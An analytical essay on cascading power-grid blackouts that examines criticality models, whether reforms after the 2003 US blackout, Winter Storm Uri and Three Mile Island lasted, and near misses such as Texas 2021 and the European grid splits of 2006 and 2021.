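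Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) conclude in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely. Suppose ten identical lines supply a region, each carrying 80 MW with a capacity of 100 MW. If two lines fail, the other eight can still supply the region by carrying exactly 100 MW each, but if three fail, the other seven overload and the whole region loses power. If each line has an independent 1% chance of failing on a stormy day, the chance of a region-wide blackout that day is about 1 in 8,800.

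On hot days, local overloads cause small blackouts in the region, and after each one the company adds capacity. The company then installs controls that prevent these small blackouts. Customers are better off at first, but nobody complains any more, so the company stops adding capacity while demand keeps growing. Once each line carries 90 MW, the loss of any two lines causes a collapse, and the chance of a collapse on a stormy day is about 1 in 230, 37 times higher than before.

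The N-1 rule would limit this decline in safety but not prevent it. The region still complies because it survives the loss of any one line, but it would not comply at 91 MW per line. The example also depends on the company responding only to blackouts. If its planners added capacity whenever the average load passed 80 MW, the new controls would prevent small blackouts without causing more large ones.

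### Doubts about the model

The strongest statistical objection is that the timing of blackouts doesn't match that of slides in a sandpile model. In the model, the waiting times between slides follow an exponential distribution, but Weron and Simonsen found more long gaps between real blackouts than that distribution would produce. They also found that about 30% of blackouts happen in July and August, whereas Carreras and colleagues had seen no regular pattern in the same records.

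These findings count against a literal sandpile model, but less clearly against the loop of demand and upgrades. If blackouts are common in summer and rare in winter, the gaps between them will be a mix of short and long even if the timing within each season is random. The number of blackouts also varied over the years, and Weron and Simonsen could not tell whether the increase after 1998 came from deregulation, changes in reporting or chance. A model that included the weather might fit both findings.

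Another objection is that grids may end up near the critical point without the loop. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) reports that when Ren, Dobson and Carreras earlier simulated repeated upgrades under growing demand, blackout sizes settled into an exponential distribution instead of the expected power law. Kornbluth and colleagues consider it more likely that grids end up near the critical point through a compromise between safety and price. In their account, companies pay to keep b below 1 because a total collapse would be intolerable, but go no further because each additional reduction costs money and prevents only limited blackouts.

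Both explanations produce similar statistics, but they have different consequences. If the loop is right, growing demand will use up the benefit of almost any upgrade, whereas if the compromise is right, a regulator who makes companies pay for a larger margin can reduce the risk for as long as the requirement lasts. Telling the two apart would take a record of whether margins shrank again after major upgrades, because the size of a blackout alone is consistent with either.

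Kornbluth and colleagues also simulated the failure of two random lines in grids that comply with the N-1 rule, including a simplified model of the grid in the western United States. In about 97% of cases, no other line overloaded. But in the western model, a cascade that did start was quite likely to become large, and almost none ended at an intermediate size. The largest cascades typically took out about 40% of the lines when all overloaded lines failed at once, but only about 6% when just the most overloaded line failed at each step and the flows then readjusted.

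Real overloaded lines usually fail one after another, so the smaller figure is probably more accurate for this kind of cascade. The result still supports part of the view that very large failures are inherent, because the N-1 rule makes cascades rare without making them small. The gap between small and large blackouts disappeared only when the researchers gave each line much more spare capacity, enough to carry roughly double its normal load.

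The risk also depends on which power stations are running, not only on load. *Changes in Cascading Failure Risk with Generator Dispatch Method and System Load Level* (Rezaei and Hines, 2013) compares two ways of choosing them on a standard test grid with three areas. With the cheapest combination that met the N-1 rule, the risk of large blackouts peaked at about 70% of the grid's usual load and fell as demand rose further. At moderate demand, cheap distant power stations could supply more of the load, so the lines between areas carried more power. One of these lines carried 181 MW at half the usual load but 31 MW at the highest load tested.

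When Rezaei and Hines instead scaled every power station up and down in proportion to demand, the only remaining risk came from blackouts of less than 5% of the load. Large failures therefore do persist in grids that meet the usual rules, as the opposing view holds, but in this case they persisted because avoiding them this way cost more.

### Blackout risk in a low-carbon Europe

A study published in *Joule* in December 2026 estimates the cost of avoiding large failures. Its preprint, *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (Titz, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026), simulates the European grid at different levels of carbon emissions. The team includes Dirk Witthaut, a physicist at the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, and engineers from the grid operator TenneT.

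For each emissions level, the researchers calculated the cheapest mix of power stations and storage, and a pattern of generation that met the N-1 rule in every three-hour period of a year. They then simulated removing pairs of lines, in about 1.1 billion cases per level, and let overloaded lines disconnect until the cascade stopped or the grid split. If the frequency in a separated part changed by more than 1 Hz per second, they counted that part as blacked out.

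By this test, a region that suddenly loses 10 GW of supply survives if its spinning machines store 500 gigawatt-seconds (GWs) of energy, but not if they store 200. In the simulations, the lowest amount of energy stored this way across the whole grid falls from 367 GWs at about today's emissions to 180 GWs at zero emissions. Electricity also travels farther, because the best sites for wind and sun are often far from cities.

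After the loss of two lines, blackouts overall are about ten times more frequent at zero emissions than at today's level. Blackouts that cut off more than 80% of demand are about 100 times more frequent, although still rare. Blackouts that cut off between 20% and 80% are unusual at every emissions level, so the distribution looks more like the gap that Kornbluth and colleagues found than like a power law.

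These ratios are not forecasts, since Titz and colleagues assume that Europe builds no new lines, that all pairs of lines are equally likely to fail, and that nobody adjusts a power station during the cascade. Their simplified calculation of power flows also cannot represent voltage instability, as the electrical engineer Miguel de Simón Martín points out in SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026). The simulations would therefore have missed the cause of the Iberian blackout. They do cover frequency disturbances, which travel farther. In 2025 these crossed the continent while the voltage problems stayed largely within the peninsula, according to *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026).

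The researchers tested two ways of bringing the risk of the largest blackouts back to today's level:

| Measure | With emissions at 20% of the 1990 level | With zero emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Add inertia, from spinning machines or electronics that imitate them | 318 GWs | Over 1,000 GWs, for about €1.1 billion a year |
| Reinforce selected lines | 12 lines, for €0.14 billion a year | Under €2.5 billion a year |

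Either measure alone would be enough, and Titz and colleagues think a combination could be cheaper. SMC España puts the cost at about 2% of what Europe now spends on its electricity system. If these estimates are roughly right, Europe could afford to reduce the risk of very large blackouts on a low-carbon grid, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such blackouts are inherent.

The estimate for new lines assumes that grid operators keep the added capacity in reserve, a condition that Carreras and his colleagues would recognize. If operators let electricity traders use it, more power will travel long distances, and the new lines could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. European rules generally favour full use of available capacity, so regulators would have to change them for the reinforcement to work as calculated.

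## Do major incidents lead to lasting improvements?

In the model that Carreras and colleagues built, engineers strengthen a grid after each blackout, and growing demand then uses up the improvement. The fourth premise in the case for bounded failure needs the improvement to last. Three tests help to tell a lasting change from a temporary one:

- **Obligation:** Can somebody penalize a company that does not make the change?
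- **Cost:** Did companies keep paying for it once memories of the incident had faded?
- **Stress:** Has a comparable strain occurred since, and did the system withstand it?

Testing whether a reform works under severe stress takes the longest. If a storm of a certain severity comes once in 20 years on average, there is a 77% chance that none will come in the next five. Even a useless reform would therefore probably go five years without a failure from such a storm.

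### From voluntary coordination to enforceable standards

On 9 November 1965, a relay in Ontario disconnected a heavily loaded power line near Niagara Falls. Engineers had set the relay years earlier, when the line carried less power. The electricity shifted to parallel lines, which disconnected too. Within minutes, about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States had lost power, some for 13 hours.

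Congress considered giving a federal agency power over reliability. The industry preferred to coordinate itself, and in 1968 it founded NERC, which wrote operating rules that companies promised to follow. NERC could not fine a company that broke them. After two large blackouts in the western states in 1996, a US Energy Department task force advised making the rules mandatory. Utilities had begun to compete, and a company that spent money on its neighbours' reliability would be at a disadvantage. Congress debated the idea for years without passing a law.

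The blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected 50 million people, began when power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working, and control-room staff did not notice for over an hour. A joint US-Canadian task force found violations of several of NERC's voluntary rules, but no one was penalized. It also found that untrimmed trees, poor training and staff who could not see the state of the grid had contributed to earlier blackouts, and that investigators had recommended remedies at the time. The task force's first recommendation, of 46, was to make the rules enforceable. Congress did so in 2005, and enforcement began almost 42 years after the 1965 blackout.

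These standards have met the obligation test ever since, and companies have kept paying for the tree-trimming they require. Trees growing into high-voltage lines now rarely cause outages. The result of the stress test is less clear. The eastern grid has had no cascade on the scale of 2003, but in September 2011 a technician's switching error in Arizona started a cascade that cut off 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico within 11 minutes. Federal investigators again found that control-room staff could not see enough of their neighbours' networks. The rules may have worked sooner on trees than on this problem because an auditor can measure the distance between a line and a tree more easily than how well staff understand what is happening on neighbouring networks.

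### A decade of advice about cold weather

Cold weather is a better test because it returns every few years. In February 2011, a freeze disabled power plants across Texas and the south-western states, and grid operators had to cut power to millions of customers in turn. FERC and NERC advised plant owners to insulate and heat exposed pipes and instruments, and to inspect them before each winter. Texas regulators had given similar advice after a freeze in 1989, and many of the plants that failed that year failed again in 2011.

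NERC turned the 2011 advice into a voluntary guideline. Neither NERC nor Texas required plants to keep running at any particular temperature, and owners who skipped winterizing saved money in every mild winter.

Winter Storm Uri hit Texas ten years later, in February 2021. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). The outages led to the largest deliberate disconnection of customers in US history, and more than 200 people died in the state. Investigators found that about four-fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures the plants could withstand, according to their owners.

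In 2021, Texas passed a law requiring power plants to prepare for cold and allowing large fines for violations. The rest of the country had no such rule in force when Winter Storm Elliott struck in December 2022. Power Magazine counted Elliott as the fifth winter storm in 11 years to disrupt the grid.

FERC approved the first national standard for protecting plants from freezing two months after Elliott, but ordered changes because its scope was unclear and its deadlines were open-ended. A revised version took effect in October 2024, 13 years after the 2011 advice, and the current version followed a year later. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* reports that the current version gives owners 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new equipment. Many owners therefore still had years to finish the work when the next severe storm came in January 2026.

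### How cold is cold enough?

The standard requires each plant to prepare for an *extreme cold weather temperature*. Owners calculate it from the hourly temperatures of every December, January and February since 2000, as the value that only 0.2% of those hours fell below. That is a little over four hours per winter on average.

The hours below the local temperature threshold are not spread evenly across winters. During Winter Storm Elliott, the temperature in Knoxville, Tennessee, stayed below the threshold for about 5 hours, rose slightly, and then stayed below it for another 20, according to an engineer cited in Power Magazine. That one storm brought almost six winters' worth of hours for which the standard does not require a plant to be ready, and they came when customers most needed heat.

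NERC (2025) reported to FERC that, according to owners, 99% of the country's winter capacity could run at its threshold temperature. After Uri, such statements from owners deserve some caution. NERC also found that breakdowns in the winter of 2024–25 were "consistent with historical performance", so the preparations had not yet visibly improved the national figures.

Results on cost have been better so far. The standard lets owners declare that they cannot reasonably protect a unit, and they did so for about 4% of capacity. Most of that was wind turbines and solar panels, for which they said no workable product existed. They cited expense for only 42 units, or 0.4% of capacity. FERC has since approved a version without the ambiguous wording about cost, and NERC's auditors have to confirm each exemption and review it every three years. These checks should help the rule last when it becomes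 unpopular after a few warm winters, but it is too new to have been tested in that way.

### Five winters of results

| Storms | Area covered by the figures | Length | Generation unavailable | Load shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | Texas and the south-central states | 13 days | 61,305 MW | 23,418 MW |
| Elliott, December 2022 | Part of the eastern grid | 6 days | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW |
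| Blair, Cora, Demi and Enzo, January 2025 | Most of the eastern grid, and Texas | 22 days | 71,022 MW | None |
| Fern and Gianna, January and February 2026 | Midwest, Northeast and South | 19 days | Comparable to January 2025 | None |

The figures up to 2025 come from FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025). Two storms in January 2024 also passed without load shedding on the high-voltage grid, according to FERC's *System Performance Review of the January 2024 Arctic Storms* (2024).

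FERC published the agencies' findings on Fern and Gianna in September 2026. The agencies attributed the good result to lessons from earlier storms, the new standards, plants starting up before the cold arrived, and emergency orders from the Energy Secretary. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, adds that power transfers between regions played a key role. The sharp fall in his headline must be relative to Uri and Elliott, since the agencies found no large change from 2025.

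NERC's president, Jim Robb, praised the preparations but said that "multiple reliability challenges brought the system close to the edge". He told Congress in *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026) that grid operators had declared 26 energy emergencies in 11 days, two of them at the highest level. About a million people still lost power because ice brought down trees and the local lines that national standards do not cover.

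### Did the reforms cause the improvement?

Storm totals are hard to compare because they cover different areas, but FERC and NERC also give separate figures for the two main grids affected. On the eastern grid, the generation out of service at the worst moment fell 37%, from 90,500 MW in Elliott to 57,396 MW in January 2025, although the later figure covers a larger area. In Texas it fell 59%, from 34,290 MW in Uri to 13,990 MW.

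Milder weather explains some of this. The average Texas weather station stayed at or below freezing for 6.4 days in a row during Uri, but for only 1.7 in the worst storms of January 2025. In the Southeast, where Elliott forced the load shedding, temperatures fell by an average of 35°F (20°C) within 12 hours during that storm, compared with 18°F (10°C) in January 2025.

Fern was harsher in some places. ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) reports that New England had its coldest winter in 20 years, and Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026) reports that PJM called the cold the worst sustained spell since the 1990s. But temperatures were higher than PJM had forecast, and closed schools and offices reduced demand. A study for the Natural Gas Council, an industry group, concludes that the reforms have not yet been tested by cold like Uri's, according to Developments Today's *Post-Uri reforms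 showed progress, not closure*. The gas industry has an interest in declaring the problem solved, which makes this conclusion somewhat more credible.

Batteries, emergency orders and imports also complicate the comparison, because they help a grid avoid load shedding but don't stop power plants from freezing. Texas batteries supplied 3,800 MW at peak times in January 2025, and in Fern they held enough charge for both the morning and evening peaks (ERCOT, 2026). PJM sent its neighbours 7,650 MW at the peak of January 2025, more than all the load shed in Elliott. In 2026 the Energy Secretary issued 20 emergency orders, some of which let plants exceed their pollution limits. ISO New England considered its order necessary because the cold had lasted so long.

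For this reason, lost generation is a better measure of the cold-weather reforms than load shed. By that measure, serious weaknesses remain. At PJM's peak demand during Fern, gas plants produced only 82% of the output planners counted on, according to the consultancy Grid Strategies. Goggin (2026) told Congress that a quarter of gas capacity in the central states from Oklahoma to North Dakota was out of service at the peak.

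Texas provides the strongest evidence that the reforms work. It has required preparation since 2021, and its inspectors had made 4,079 visits to power plants and transmission sites by October 2025. Outages at plants other than wind and solar exceeded 30,000 MW in Uri but stayed between about 8,000 and 10,000 MW in each of three later storms, according to grid operator figures cited by Power Magazine. Texas did not declare an emergency during Fern (ERCOT, *Winter Storm Fern*, 2026). Milder weather alone is unlikely to explain three similar results in a row, though none of those storms was as cold for as long as Uri.

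Gas producers seem to have improved their cold-weather performance without being ordered to, since they lose sales when a well freezes. Freeze protection for gas wells and pipelines is still voluntary in most of North America, yet the drop in US gas production shrank from about 25% in Winter Storm Uri to 18% in Elliott, 12% in January 2024 and under 8% in January 2025. In Fern, production was down about 13% at its lowest point, which suggests that mild weather had made the earlier improvement look larger than it was.

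### Will growth use up the improvement?

NERC expected peak demand in the winter of 2025–26 to be 20.2 GW higher than the year before, while resources had grown by only 9.4 GW, according to Power Magazine. Most of the added resources were batteries and agreements with customers to cut their use, which help less in a long freeze. The margin between supply and demand can therefore shrink even when plants are better prepared, much as the model of upgrades and growing demand predicts.

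More generation is available for the next winter than a year earlier, but demand from data centres has left a smaller margin for error (The Times Leader, *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold*, 2026). Most power plants have prepared for extreme cold, yet Robb still sees "serious reliability risks" (Walton, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*, 2026). Freeze protection can last for decades without making the whole grid safer, because cold-weather standards don't limit how fast demand grows.

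### Optus: two failures in two years

The Australian telephone company Optus lost its national network early on 8 November 2023, and the outage lasted most of the day. A software upgrade elsewhere in its parent company's network had changed the routing information Optus received. The volume of this information exceeded a preset safety limit on about 90 Optus routers, which all disconnected themselves. About 10 million customers lost service, and 2,145 people could not reach Triple Zero, the emergency number.

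Australian phones can normally make emergency calls through any company's network, but a phone searches for another network only if it can't detect its own. Some Optus towers kept transmitting although they could no longer connect calls, so phones stayed attached to them. A government review by Richard Bean, a former telecommunications regulator, recommended that towers switch off when they lose contact with the core of the network, and that a custodian oversee the whole emergency-call system. The government accepted all 18 of his recommendations in April 2024, and Optus later paid more than A$12 million in penalties.

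Emergency calls on the Optus network failed again on 18 September 2025, during a firewall upgrade. For about 14 hours, many callers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales could not reach Triple Zero, although ordinary calls still worked. The outage blocked 455 emergency calls, and reports linked it to at least two deaths.

Optus's board asked Kerry Schott, who had chaired Australia's Energy Security Board, to investigate. Her review, published that December, found at least ten mistakes. Optus had given its contractor, Nokia, the wrong instructions, and engineers did not divert calls away from the equipment before they started work. Checks after the upgrade missed the fault. Several customers told Optus's call centre that they could not reach Triple Zero, but staff did not pass the warnings on. Managers did not understand the problem until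 early afternoon, about 13 hours after it began. The board accepted Schott's 21 recommendations.

The 2023 reforms fail the obligation test for most of this period. The custodian still had no legal powers when the second failure happened, about 17 months after the government had agreed to create it. Parliament passed the law within weeks of that failure. Quicker action on the towers would probably not have helped, because that remedy suited a total breakdown and in 2025 only the path for emergency calls had broken. The towers were still connected to the core network, so nothing would have triggered them to switch off or phones to look for another network. One test call to Triple Zero after the upgrade would have revealed the fault in minutes, whatever its cause.

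### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry has a much better record of learning. Eighteen months before a relief valve stuck open in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Staff there worked out what had happened and closed a backup valve. Nobody clearly warned the staff at Three Mile Island, and they misread the same fault.

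The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered changes at every plant. Owners had to install instruments that showed whether the relief valve was actually open, improve their control rooms and train staff on realistic simulators. Emergency procedures had required staff to identify the accident before they could look up the response. These were replaced with procedures that started from instrument readings, such as falling water pressure, and gave steps for keeping the core cool even if staff did not yet know what had gone wrong.

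Before the end of 1979 the industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant every couple of years, grades it and passes on lessons from other plants. The chief executives see one another's grades, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. An accident at one company's reactor could lead the public to reject other companies' reactors too, so each owner had reason to care about the others' standards.

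These changes meet all three tests. The Commission could shut down a plant that refused them. They survived decades of cost-cutting, partly because well-run plants also earn more. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. The changes were tested in June 1985, again at Davis-Besse, when the plant lost all the pumps that normally help to cool the reactor and the relief valve failed to close. Staff shut the backup valve and restored the pumps, and the core was unharmed.

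Even in an industry with strong rules, cost pressure can return through individual exceptions. In 2001 the FirstEnergy subsidiary that owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to let it postpone an inspection. Workers later found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, down to a thin steel lining. The Commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay.

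### When hardening lasts, and how far it reaches

The reforms that lasted gave somebody a reason to look for lapses between disasters. Nuclear inspectors and Texas weatherization inspectors visit on a schedule, so they may catch cutbacks before anything fails. The 2011 advice on cold weather had no such check, and most plant owners found out whether they had done enough only when Winter Storm Uri arrived. It also helps if a measure pays for itself in ordinary years, as running reactors better did. Companies can then adopt it voluntarily, which probably explains some of the progress in gas production.

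Lasting measures may still protect only against a repeat of the same failure. Freezing caused 44% of plant outages in Winter Storm Uri and 18% of those with a known cause in January 2025. The share caused by mechanical and electrical faults rose from 21% to 54%, and FERC and NERC call these faults a "critical and persistent gap". The drop in freezing's share exaggerates the success against it. Owners had recorded a cause for only 42% of the 2025 outages, and if the rest followed the same pattern, freezing caused about 2,000 outages, compared with about 1,800 in Uri. However, the 2025 storms lasted longer and the figures cover a larger area.

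Some measures work against a wider range of threats because they protect a function, whatever endangers it. Nuclear procedures that start from instrument readings are one example. Since the Fukushima accident of 2011, American reactors have also had to keep portable pumps and generators, which can cool a reactor regardless of why it lost power. Florida's grid coordinators had built up contacts with gas suppliers to prepare for hurricanes and heat, and in January 2025 they used them to get through a freeze.

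Grid operators have also become better at forecasting demand in a storm, and the number of unavailable black-start plants on the eastern grid fell from 155 in Elliott to 98 in January 2025. A working black-start plant is useful after any kind of collapse. But specific repairs are easier for investigators to recommend and for regulators to enforce than general capabilities are. Hardening therefore supports the fourth premise best for hazards that return in a familiar form, such as cold weather and overgrown trees. Earlier incidents help with a failure nobody has seen before, such as Spain's collapse from high voltage, mainly if they led to better ways to contain damage and restore service.

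## Near misses: what narrow escapes show

A *near miss* is an event that came close to a much larger failure. Because large grids rarely collapse, near misses supply much of the evidence about how well protection works under severe stress. On the bounded view, each escape shows that the defences hold. For example, the Swiss grid operator titled its account of a day when Europe's grid split in two *The systems and processes worked correctly* (Bos, 2021). But on the inherent view, each escape is one draw from a range of possible outcomes that includes collapse.

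### Texas, 15 February 2021

During Winter Storm Uri, demand in Texas reached a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February, and the grid met it. From about 10 p.m., power plants began to fail faster, mostly because equipment froze, and the grid lost about 6,000 MW more of generation in three hours. The Texas grid has only direct-current links to its neighbours, so generators elsewhere could not help hold up its frequency.

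ERCOT, the grid operator, tries to keep 2,300 MW of fast reserves, enough to replace a nuclear unit and the next largest unit at once. By 12:09 a.m. it had less than that, and operators called on customers who had agreed to cut their use, but plants kept failing. At 1:18 a.m. the loss of a single 133 MW unit lowered the grid's frequency by 0.03 Hz because the remaining generators had almost no spare output. Two minutes later, ERCOT began ordering load shedding. The sequence below comes from FERC and NERC's inquiry into the storm.

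| Time | Event | Frequency | Total load shedding ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | First order, for 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:26 | Frequency recovers, then falls as more plants fail | 60.001 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 | Second order, for 1,000 MW | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 | Third order, for 3,000 MW | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:51 | Timers start on generator relays | Below 59.4 Hz | 5,000 MW |
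| 1:54 | Lowest point | 59.304 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 | Fourth order, for 3,500 MW; timers stop | 59.401 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 | Fifth order, for 2,000 MW | Rising | 10,500 MW |
| 2:02 | Frequency back to normal | Above 60 Hz | 10,500 MW |

The timers belonged to relays that protect generators from running too slowly. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW, more than a quarter of the generation still running, and could have blacked out the whole grid.

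Control-room operators stopped this failure with 4 minutes 37 seconds to spare. That is a short time for manual load shedding, because ERCOT does not disconnect customers itself but instructs transmission companies to do it. At 2:02 a.m. the companies were still carrying out the last two orders. The early orders were also small. Between 1:35 and 1:49 ERCOT ordered only 1,000 MW of load shedding, while the grid lost over 3,000 MW of generation. FERC and NERC nevertheless concluded that the operators had used their emergency measures correctly.

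Automatic load shedding was one more defence. In Texas it starts at 59.3 Hz, only 0.004 Hz below the lowest frequency reached, and a few relays acted early and cut off 276 MW of demand. Texas reserves at least 25% of demand for this purpose, or about 15,400 MW at that moment. Shedding it all could have offset most of a 17,000 MW loss. But FERC and NERC warn that sudden automatic cuts could also have pushed the voltage or frequency too high and disconnected more plants. They think only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

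Load shedding also weakened other protections as the day went on. By the evening ERCOT needed to shed 20,000 MW, and companies had so few circuits left to disconnect that they used some of those reserved for automatic load shedding. If the frequency had plunged again, those circuits could not have been disconnected automatically to help. Load shedding also cut power to gas wells and processing plants, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations.

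Recovery from a collapse would have been slow. ERCOT paid 13 power plants to be ready for a black start, and six of them had outages that week, lasting from 4 to 127 hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down*. Two of the six had alternative generators, which also failed. The outages did not necessarily coincide, so more than seven plants may have been available at 1:51 a.m. Still, Bill Magness, then ERCOT's chief executive, said a black start could have taken weeks. The cold was a common cause of failure, disabling both the power stations that kept the grid running and the plants meant to restart it.

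### Virginia, 22 July 2026

In northern Virginia, the trouble came from a sudden loss of demand. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled free of its fitting and caused a short circuit. The conductor apparently came loose because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat, according to preliminary findings from PJM and the utility Dominion in Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026).

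Relays cleared the fault in two or three cycles, at most a twentieth of a second, as designed. The line then reconnected automatically several times, because many faults, such as lightning strikes, are gone within seconds. This fault persisted, so each reconnection repeated the short circuit and disturbed the voltage again. Data centres monitor their incoming voltage and switch to backup power if it looks abnormal. By 7:56:33, data centres using 2,970 MW had left the grid.

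When the first data centres switched to backup power, the lines carried less electricity, so the voltage rose. Many *capacitors*, which supply reactive power to heavily loaded lines, were still connected and pushed the voltage up further. The high voltage then caused more data centres to switch to backup power. This second wave came 67 seconds after the first and removed another 1,099 MW of demand.

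High voltage may not fully explain the second wave. The line's last two reconnection attempts came 15 and 10 seconds before that wave, and Dominion reports that data centres disconnected during these attempts. The preliminary figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the two waves total 4,069 MW but demand across PJM fell by 3,779 MW. Both companies put the loss at roughly 3,800 MW.

A similar process blacked out Spain in 2025, but no third wave followed in Virginia. Some capacitors disconnected automatically, nearby power stations absorbed reactive power, and Dominion connected two shunt reactors within two and a half minutes of the second wave.

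Generation now exceeded demand across the wider grid, and the frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM's control room told power stations to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within its permitted range in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour, and PJM reports no significant effect on reliability.

PJM met the rule's time limit with 21 minutes to spare, but that does not measure how far the grid was from collapse. Voltage was a greater concern than frequency, because Dominion's area lost 22% of its demand in about a minute, while PJM as a whole lost less than 4% and shares its frequency with most of eastern North America. The important margin is how much further the voltage could have risen before power stations disconnected too, and the preliminary findings include no estimate of it.

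Two similar events had already happened in Dominion's area, on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025. Each removed about 1,500 MW of load, and the 2026 event was about two and a half times as large. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said data centres should stay connected through a fault that relays clear normally, but are "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like". Federal regulators had ordered mandatory standards for data centres six days before the 2026 event.

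### Europe, November 2006

The European grid disturbance of 4 November 2006 cut off more than 15 million households, so it was a near miss only in the sense that the whole continent did not black out. It began when the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double power line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass underneath. The shipyard had asked to move the passage three hours earlier, and E.ON Netz did not tell neighbouring operators about the new time until that evening.

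*System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the investigation by UCTE, the association that then coordinated Europe's grid operators, found that the grid no longer met the N-1 rule and that E.ON Netz's staff had relied on experience instead of calculating whether it would. One line to a neighbouring network was close to its limit, and the staff had not taken into account that the relay at the far end would disconnect the line at 2,100 amperes, compared with 3,000 at their own end.

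When the current on a power line kept rising, operators rearranged the connections at a substation, expecting to lower it by about 80 amperes, but it rose by 67. The line disconnected two seconds later, and after another 15 seconds a cascade had split the continental grid into three parts.

The western part lost imports of about 8,900 MW, and its frequency fell to about 49 Hz. Many wind farms and small power plants disconnected at that level, which brought the total loss of generation there to 10,900 MW. Automatic load shedding stopped the fall. Together with a few manual cuts, it disconnected about 17,000 MW of demand, nearly twice what the split alone would have required.

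The north-eastern part had the opposite problem, a surplus of more than 10,000 MW. Its frequency rose to 51.4 Hz, and power stations were not required to stay connected above 51.5 Hz. The frequency came down mainly because 6,200 MW of wind power disconnected. Wind farms had also disconnected in the west, where the loss deepened the shortage.

The wind farms then reconnected automatically and without coordination, and the surplus grew again. By 22:35, equipment in Poland and the Czech Republic was carrying up to 140% of its limit, and UCTE saw "a real danger of further splitting". Control-room operators relieved the lines by adjusting power stations and starting pumps. They had reunited the whole grid 38 minutes after the split.

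### Europe, January 2021

The continental grid split again on 8 January 2021. Demand was low in the Balkans because of warm weather and the Orthodox Christmas holiday, and high in the colder west. About 5,800 MW was flowing north-west across the boundary where the grid would split. Some of it passed through a *busbar coupler*, a switch that joins two sections of a substation, at Ernestinovo in Croatia. A power line there had been out of service for three days, which added about 400 MW to the flow through the coupler, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), the main volume of the official investigation.

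Alarms about the coupler had been going off since noon, but staff considered the situation stable because their forecasts showed no further overload. Their grid model treated the two sections of the substation as a single point, so its automatic N-1 calculations could not simulate losing the coupler. Soon after 14:00 the flow rose above the forecast, and staff were still discussing what to do when the coupler disconnected at 14:04:25. A Serbian line disconnected 24 seconds later, and by 14:05:09 the grid had separated completely, according to Modern Power Systems.

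The frequency fell to 49.74 Hz in the north-west area and rose to 50.6 Hz in the south-east area. Automatic systems in France and Italy cut off about 1,700 MW of demand from industrial customers who had agreed to this by contract, and the Nordic countries and Britain sent up to 595 MW through direct-current cables. Few other customers lost power. Operators rejoined the two areas in about an hour.

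The investigators concluded in ENTSO-E's summary that operators had handled this split better than the one in 2006, partly because of lessons from the earlier one. Those lessons led to a shared system that shows operators the state of the grid across Europe. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the reforms, because the shortage in 2021 was about a third smaller. The contracts with industrial customers worked as intended, but they only limited the damage after the split. A similar weakness allowed the split in both years: staff had no correct N-1 calculation for the equipment that failed.

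### How much margin was left?

The table shows how much of the distance between normal operation and a danger point each event used up. The European figures for both years use the 2006 requirement that power stations stay connected between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz.

| Event | Danger point | Closest approach | Margin used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2021 | 9 minutes below 59.4 Hz | 4 minutes 23 seconds | 49% |
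| Europe 2006, west | 47.5 Hz | About 49 Hz | 40% |
| Europe 2006, north-east | 51.5 Hz | About 51.4 Hz | 93% |
| Europe 2021, north-west | 47.5 Hz | 49.74 Hz | 10% |
| Europe 2021, south-east | 51.5 Hz | 50.6 Hz | 40% |

These percentages probably overstate how safe the grids were, because some equipment disconnects well before the official limit. In 2021 about 5,200 MW of generation disconnected, some of it in breach of national rules, although the frequency never left the range of 49 to 51 Hz. ENTSO-E's investigators assume that a much larger share of generation would disconnect in a more severe event.

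### What a run of escapes can prove

Suppose a grid has had n dangerous events and none of them ended in collapse. If the events are independent and each has the same chance p of collapse, the probability of this record is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Events without a collapse | Highest compatible chance of collapse per event |
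|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

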